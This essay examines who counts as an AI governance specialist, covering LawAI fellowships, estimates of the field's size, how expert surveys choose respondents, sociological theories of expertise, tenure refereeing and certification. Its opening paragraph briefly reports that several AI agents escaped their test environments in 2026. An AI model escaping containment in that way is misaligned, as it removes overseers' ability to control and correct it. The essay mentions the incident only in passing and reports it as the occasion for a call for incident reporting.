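LawAI also advises companies and governments, and its staff take public positions. After several AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold, one of its directors, called for mandatory incident reporting (LawAI, 2026). A law school might reasonably ask whether a LawAI fellow is free to argue against a position like this.

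LawAI guarantees its fellows' independence in writing. Its outside funders may not direct or veto fellows' research or influence who is chosen. Once hired, fellows choose their own questions and conclusions, publish without prior approval, and may criticise LawAI and its funders. They don't have to do consulting work and can ask to be kept apart from it entirely. They sign a confidentiality agreement but keep the rights to their scholarship, provided it contains no confidential information.

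The guarantees are weaker before a fellow arrives. LawAI chooses people partly by how well their interests match its own, and asks whether their research is suited to changes at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. A scholar who shares Hurwitz's doubts could apply but would be an awkward fit. LawAI also discloses that some employees have donated to it and may influence hiring. A third year depends on LawAI judging the first two a success and having the money, so a fellow who hopes for one might avoid a controversial conclusion even if nobody at LawAI would have objected.

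Law schools will get better evidence when the fellows start to publish. If some of them oppose LawAI's proposals in print and still get its help with job applications, hiring committees will have good reason to trust the guarantees.

### Where people have gone

The two law fellowships have no placements to report. Both are new, and neither LawAI nor Alabama appears to have named a first fellow.

GovAI has more experience with its three-month fellowships. A year after finishing, about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance, and most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields. This is a good result, but GovAI picks its fellows from thousands of applicants, and many fellows might have found such jobs anyway. The destinations it names are mostly government bodies, think tanks and AI companies. GovAI does not say how many alumni became professors, so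 the figure doesn't establish whether its programmes help people get jobs in university departments.

LawAI says its earlier summer fellows also went to government, AI companies, think tanks and universities, but it gives no numbers. It received 9.5 times as many applications for its seasonal fellowship in 2025 as in 2024.

The careers of the symposium's organisers show that people can move between fellowships and professorships in either direction. Salib held Harvard's Climenko fellowship, a general programme for future law professors, and then became an assistant professor at the University of Houston. Frazier was an assistant professor at St. Thomas University before becoming the first AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas, according to Texas Law's *Contact the AI Innovation and Law Program*. He has also been a senior research fellow at LawAI. Fellowships can evidently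 attract people who are already professors, perhaps because a fellowship lets them work on AI full time.

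## Who counts as an AI governance specialist

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an estimate of the field's size, probably doesn't count Kevin Frazier, though most people would call him an AI governance specialist. He has worked at two universities and LawAI, and none of them is on the estimate's published list of organisations.

Universities, employers, funders and survey teams use at least seven tests to decide who is a specialist. Each test can include people who aren't specialists and miss some who are.

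| Test | Who applies it | Wrongly included | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree or department | University hiring committees | Political scientists or lawyers who know little about AI | Officials and engineers with years of governance work |
| Publications | Hiring committees, editors, some survey teams | Authors of a single fashionable article | People who draft rules, or whose reports databases miss |
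| Job at a governance institute | People who estimate the field's size | Support staff | Professors in ordinary departments |
| Self-chosen label | Users of Google Scholar profiles | Anyone who likes the label | Specialists who call themselves contract or arms-control scholars |
| Professional certificate | Companies | People who know the rules but do no research | Most researchers, who have no reason to take the exam |
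| Selection for a survey or government panel | Survey teams, governments | Well-connected generalists | People the organisers don't know |
| Recognition by other specialists | Journals, tenure committees | Allies of established specialists | Newcomers and critics |

These tests give different results for the hypothetical political scientist who studies data-centre inspections. She has the right degree for a political science department but no articles in its journals. She has written reports with a governance institute but is not on its staff. She would have qualified for a large 2025 survey, which was open to people with three substantive research contributions, because she has four. A bank's compliance officer with a certificate in AI governance would probably fail all three tests but could still decide which AI systems the bank may use.

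### Three numbers for three groups

The 2025 estimate lists 45 organisations with a total of 489 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in non-technical AI safety work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one full-time job or two half-time ones. The accompanying text gives slightly higher totals of 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. The author found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their websites, and guessed how much of each one's staff time went to AI safety.

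These 489 FTEs are not all researchers. The largest employer on the list is the European AI Office, with 50. Groups classified as advocacy have 79, including 20 at Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. The list includes some university research centres but no law school or political science department, so the estimate leaves out law professors like Arbel.

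Some of the entries also seem too high. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 FTEs, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to governing the most advanced AI. GovAI's 40 FTEs match its entire staff at the end of 2025, when its research team had 17 people. Another reader, who works at a technical research centre, expected most of the errors to be undercounts, because many people do relevant work at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety organisations.

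The same author had estimated 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022. At the 30% annual growth that the 2025 analysis reports, that number would have reached only about 220 in three years, not 500. Much of the apparent increase therefore probably comes from organisations that the earlier estimate missed.

The author also found over 300 Google Scholar profiles with the tag "AI governance", up from 45 in 2022. Researchers choose these tags themselves. Some of the new profiles presumably belong to people who entered the field, and others to people who had studied data protection or technology ethics for years and changed their tags. The tag doesn't distinguish work on frontier AI from work on, say, hospital software. It also misses people who write only reports and have no profile.

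A much larger number comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), whose members mostly help organisations comply with privacy law. *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification* (Jacob, 2024) reported that the IAPP launched the exam for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate in March 2024. The IAPP has since sold its 10,000th training for the certificate, according to *AI governance professionals* (Casovan, Brown and Ibeji). People can buy the training without passing the exam, so this is not the number of certificate holders, which the IAPP does not appear to publish.

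The exam lasts two hours and 45 minutes and has 85 scored questions, according to IAPP. Training Camp, a company that prepares people for it, says it is multiple choice and has no prerequisites, so a candidate could pass without having written anything about AI.

Most people who buy the training are probably adding AI to an existing job. IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* draws on a survey of more than 1,600 people from over 60 countries. About 36% had AI responsibilities, and 98% of those also worked on privacy, according to a summary by the compliance company Captain Compliance. They might typically check whether a firm's recruitment software complies with the EU's AI Act. This is AI governance in the broad sense, but it is very different from studying how two rival states could verify a limit on training AI models.

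The three figures therefore represent jobs at selected organisations, researchers who use a particular label, and course sales. They can't be added together, because some people belong to more than one group and nobody knows how many. Nobody appears to have repeated the FTE estimate or the profile count in 2026.

The overlap between lists could actually help to estimate how many people are missing from all of them. Biologists use this method to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two lists of specialists have *a* and *b* names, with *m* names in common, the estimated total is

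*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 tagged profiles and a list of 400 institute staff have 60 names in common. The estimate is then 2,000 people. This method is valid only if being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. Institute staff may be more likely than other specialists to use the tag, which would make the estimate too low, so researchers would need a third list, perhaps of authors, to check it.

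### How surveys choose their experts

Policymakers often encounter specialists as a percentage, as in "most experts expect". The percentage depends on whom the survey team invited and who replied.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal), the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed its own members and partner institutes. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey from GovAI, is a useful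 comparison because the researchers picked each participant individually.

| Survey | How people qualified | Invited | Took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Two years in a relevant role, or three research contributions | 826 by traceable routes | 272, of whom 163 by traceable routes | 20% by traceable routes |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Significant national security experience | 350 | 111 | 32% |
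| Brandt and Segal | Membership of CFR or a partner network | Not given | 362, some only in part | Not given |
| Schuett and colleagues | Publications and role, as judged by the authors | 92 | 51 | 55% |

About 40% of the participants in the Delphi study joined through channels with no known response rate, including a public form for self-nomination. Participants rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge. They gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years.

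People who think a risk is serious are more likely to study it, volunteer for a survey about it, and feel qualified to rate it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates. They also cite research in which subject experts gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records did. Repeated survey rounds can correct participants' misunderstandings but can't add the views of people who never took part.

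Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks and asked them to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. Of those who replied, 87% had served in the US government, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Most put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. A larger sample reduces only random error, not bias in who is invited or who replies, although the report's foreword presents the number of respondents as protection against bias.

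Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that their sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important issue. To illustrate with invented numbers, if half of the 350 people invited were alarmed about AI, and 44% of them replied compared with 20% of the others, the response rate would be 32%, as in the real survey, but 77 of the 112 respondents (69%) would be alarmed. Respondents were paid $150, which may have attracted a few of the less interested.

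They also cite the Delphi study as evidence that AI experts share some of the practitioners' concerns. Tkeshelashvili is one of that study's many listed authors, a large number of whom also took part as experts. One person barely affects the averages, but if the two surveys recruited through overlapping networks, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups would be.

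CFR's survey shows most clearly how the choice of respondents can change a result. Overall, 54% expected the ability to build frontier AI to spread to dozens of states and other organisations by 2035, and 46% expected it to remain concentrated. Concentration was expected by 61% of those aged 35 to 49, 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or over. The oldest group made up 41% of the respondents who gave their age. Without them, a majority of about 57% would have expected concentration.

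*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* is a survey summary written for general readers. Of the experts surveyed, 73% rated their knowledge of international relations or global governance at four or five out of five, but only 39% rated their knowledge of AI that highly, and 9% gave governance or international law as their main field. Their view that governance will be fragmented is worth hearing because they know how states behave, but their forecast of how many actors will be able to build frontier models deserves less weight.

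A high response rate doesn't solve the problem if the list of people invited is narrow. Schuett and colleagues had the highest rate of the four surveys, but they admit that they probably favoured people they already knew. Their respondents agreed with almost all of 50 proposed safety practices. On a scale from −2 to 2, staff of AI companies gave the practices an average of 1.54 and academics 1.16, so average agreement would have been somewhat lower with more academics in the sample. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include people from aviation, nuclear safety and other industries where accidents can be catastrophic. These people might well notice practices missing from the 50.

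Technical surveys have similar problems. *Expert Survey* (2025) mainly invited people who had contributed relevant research, and 53 of 515 completed it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), about 10% of 1,090 people replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) included 29 European experts, few of them from industry.

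Defining specialists by practical experience produces a different group. Smith et al. (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, counted as policymakers anyone who had informed or advised on AI regulation or governance. They found 56, partly through their own contacts and partly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. An official who drafts AI rules would qualify even if they had published nothing, and on a generous reading, someone who had once advised a local council on AI would too.

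Governments can use different criteria. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel whose members must have scientific or technical expertise in AI and be independent of AI developers. The independence requirement would exclude about half of the "leading experts" who answered GovAI's survey, because 25 of the 51 worked for AI companies.

### A lawyer, an engineer and four sociologists

The tests are hard to reconcile. For example, a lawyer who has never trained a model and an engineer who has never read a statute might both want to work on whether an agency should approve frontier models before release. Three ideas from sociology help explain what each would need to count as a specialist.

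Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied what he called boundary-work, how scientists persuade others that their work is science and a rival's is not. His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured to the public in Victorian London. Tyndall's rivals were the clergy, who had authority over explanations of nature, and self-taught engineers, whom many Britons credited, rather than scientists, with the Industrial Revolution.

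Tyndall emphasised evidence when he set science against religion, and theory and the search for causes when he set it against engineering. In his dispute with religion, he encouraged an experiment to see whether a national day of prayer would reduce deaths in a chosen hospital. Jobs were at stake as well as prestige, and his friend Thomas Huxley complained in 1874 that skill in biology could not "surely be convertible into bread and cheese".

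An engineer can argue that serious AI governance requires an understanding of how models work, which excludes the lawyer. The lawyer can reply that governance is about legitimate authority, and that a technical test without legal force is only advice. Both descriptions are accurate, and each favours the person who gives it. Gieryn's theory explains why such arguments persist, but it doesn't show which qualifications the work needs.

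Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) examines how professions compete for jurisdiction, his term for a profession's control of a task. A profession claims jurisdiction by showing that its abstract knowledge lets it diagnose a problem, reason about it and treat it. It then needs the legal system, the public and people in the workplace to accept the claim.

If a model gives dangerous advice about viruses, a lawyer may see a breach of duty and recommend a licence condition, while an engineer may see a fault in training and recommend new tests. Neither can easily do the whole job, so they might divide it, with the engineer measuring the danger and the lawyer deciding what the agency is allowed to do about it. One could also become the other's subordinate. If the law requires a lawyer to sign every approval, the lawyer has more power, even though the engineer's knowledge may matter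 more.

The IAPP's certificate fits Abbott's account well, since an association of privacy professionals is claiming a neighbouring task. In September 2026 the IAPP published a classification of AI governance work, described by Casovan in *AI Governance Skills Framework*. The classification, based partly on job advertisements from that year, has eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance work. The lawyer and the engineer would both fit into it, but in different types of job.

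Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between contributory and interactional expertise is more useful for judging individuals. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) defines contributory expertise as enough to advance a field, and interactional expertise as enough to hold an informed conversation with the people who do. People acquire interactional expertise mainly by talking with specialists over a long time, and rarely by reading alone. Collins acquired it by studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a later test, other physicists could not reliably distinguish his written answers from a specialist's.

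A lawyer who has spent three years among AI engineers may be able to explain why a compute threshold misses some dangerous models, and notice when a colleague's argument depends on it. The lawyer still couldn't design a better test. An engineer who works with lawyers may understand why an inspector needs statutory authority to enter a data centre, but should not draft the statute. Without that contact, each has contributory expertise in their own field and no expertise in the other.

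This suggests that a sensible standard for most of the field is the ability to contribute to one discipline and talk competently with specialists in at least one other. It would include the experienced lawyer and exclude one who only cites technical papers. It is harder to apply than a degree requirement because someone has to judge how competently a person talks with those specialists. It also assumes that AI governance brings together existing disciplines. But if combining law and engineering is a skill of its own, people could contribute to AI governance without being outstanding in either, and departments that look for excellence in one discipline would miss them.

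### Who can judge the work

Tenure committees, search committees and journals need referees to assess a specialist's work. They can usually agree on who is qualified to do this in an established subfield, but it is harder to agree in AI governance, so the choice of referees can decide the outcome before anyone reads the work.

American universities commonly want tenure letters from professors who hold at least the rank the candidate is seeking, and they try to avoid the candidate's advisers and co-authors. Suppose, with invented proportions, that a third of the 300 people with the Google Scholar tag are professors and a third of those have tenure, which leaves about 33. If a quarter of them have advised or written with the candidate, 25 remain. If one in five of those is a political scientist, a political science department has five people to ask. Five is enough for one case, but the same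 five would get a request for every candidate in the field.

Relaxing the rule on rank would help, because the person who knows most about inspecting data centres may work at GovAI and have no academic title. But that person may not know what a political science department expects of a candidate after six years, and a dean may give their letter little weight. Institute researchers are also more likely to share a funder with the candidate, since one grant-maker funds so much of the field.

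A department could instead request letters from distinguished political scientists who don't work on AI. Their letters would be independent and carry more authority with colleagues, but these scholars could not check the technical claims.

Universities have long faced this choice. Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, has a chapter on the 1836 contest for the chair of logic and metaphysics at Edinburgh. One candidate, George Combe, was a leading phrenologist who believed that the shape of the skull revealed character. He supplied a volume of testimonials, but the town council chose the philosopher William Hamilton. Most of the people who knew phrenology best believed in it, so a panel of specialists would have reached the wrong conclusion despite their knowledge. AI governance has much better evidence behind it than phrenology did, but the example is a good reason to include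 at least one outsider among the letter writers.

Journal editors can divide the work more easily. If a security journal receives an article on monitoring data-centre traffic, its editor can ask an arms-control scholar and a hardware engineer to check the claims in their own fields. A third referee, with interactional expertise in both, could check whether the parts fit together. Such referees are scarce and probably already get too many requests.

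A department hiring its first AI governance specialist has no such specialist to put on the search committee. The committee's members will tend to rely on signals they recognise, such as a famous journal or a well-known adviser, and these favour candidates who resemble the existing faculty. An outside member would help only if that person knows AI governance and not just computing.

These choices also reinforce one another. Someone who knows the organisers of a survey is more likely to be included in it as an expert, and then more likely to be invited onto a government panel. Editors and department chairs can easily find panel members. None of these steps is unreasonable, but together they can help someone build a reputation because of whom they knew early on. An equally good researcher in Nairobi or at a small law school may never be considered. In the Delphi study, 79% of participants were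 from Europe or North America, despite an effort to recruit widely.

### Whether to agree on a standard

IAPP makes the most detailed case for a common standard. It wants a shared body of knowledge, recognised credentials, codes of conduct and laws that require organisations to appoint qualified people. Its model is the privacy profession, where demand jumped after European law made many organisations designate a data protection officer, and organisations struggled to find enough of them. IAPP expects AI governance to need hundreds of thousands of professionals and argues that training should start before the laws are in place.

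IAPP sells the training and the certificate, so it would benefit from such a rule. Even so, a company that must assess hundreds of AI systems needs some way to tell whether an applicant knows the relevant law, and an exam is fairer than relying on personal contacts. The auditors' association ISACA is adding its own governance-focused AI credential (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*), which could leave employers with several standards instead of one.

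A standard would also help researchers. Doctoral students would know what to learn, and editors would have a list of people to ask. Statisticians could track specialists through the job market, which nobody can do while the size of the group depends on the test used to define it.

The main argument against an early standard is that the material it would cover keeps changing. IAPP has expanded its exam to cover AI laws passed since the EU's. Casovan describes the field's rules as "still in flux" and thinks the market must mature before IAPP can match its job profiles to an established European framework. A university that builds a degree or a tenure rule around today's questions may keep it for decades, while an association can revise an exam in a year.

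Anyone writing a standard would also have to decide what AI governance is about. Researchers who follow Dafoe might require knowledge of catastrophic risk and treat discrimination by ordinary software as a side issue, while those who share Veale's views might do the reverse. Whichever group lost would find it harder to publish and get hired, even though their disagreement is one of the most important in the field. The aviation and nuclear specialists whom Schuett and colleagues wanted to hear from would probably not qualify under either standard.

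The case for a certificate is good for compliance work, where someone has to apply existing rules, but weak for research. For research, it would be better to ask what a person can judge than whether they are a specialist. Saeri and colleagues did this by letting participants skip risks they did not know well. All 272 participants had passed the entry test, but only between 34 and 163 of them rated any given risk. Some may have skipped risks to save time, but it seems likely that few people are experts on the whole field.

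Journals and tenure committees could easily copy this by asking each referee to state which claims in the work they are competent to assess. A chair who received three letters on the data-centre researcher would then know whether anyone had checked the engineering.
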